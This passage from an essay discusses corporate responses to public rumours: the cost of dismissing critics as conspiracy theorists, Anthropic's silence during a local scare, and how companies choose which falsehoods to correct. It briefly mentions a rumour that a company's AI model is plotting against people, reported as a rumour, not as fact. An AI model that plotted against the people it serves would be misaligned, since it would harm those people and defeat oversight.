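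Calling critics conspiracy theorists can silence a sound complaint, such as the Franklin Township residents' correct suspicion that a large technology company was hiding behind an unknown name. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), Michael Wood found that calling a claim a conspiracy theory did not reduce belief in it. The label could still discourage people from repeating the claim in public, which would deprive officials of a warning.

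But saying nothing also does harm. While Anthropic stayed silent on 30 November, frightened people were getting advice from strangers online. Often only the company knows the facts, and fear of seeming manipulative is a poor excuse for withholding them from people who need them. A company can correct the false part of a claim and concede the rest. If residents say that a disguised company plans to drain their river, for example, the company can publish how much water it will use and admit that it hid its name.

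A company chooses which falsehoods to correct, and it has much more reason to deny a rumour that its model is plotting against people than one that makes the model sound extremely powerful. Tufekci's sharpest complaint about the RSA rumour was that Anthropic could have ended it with one post but kept quiet while its share price rose.
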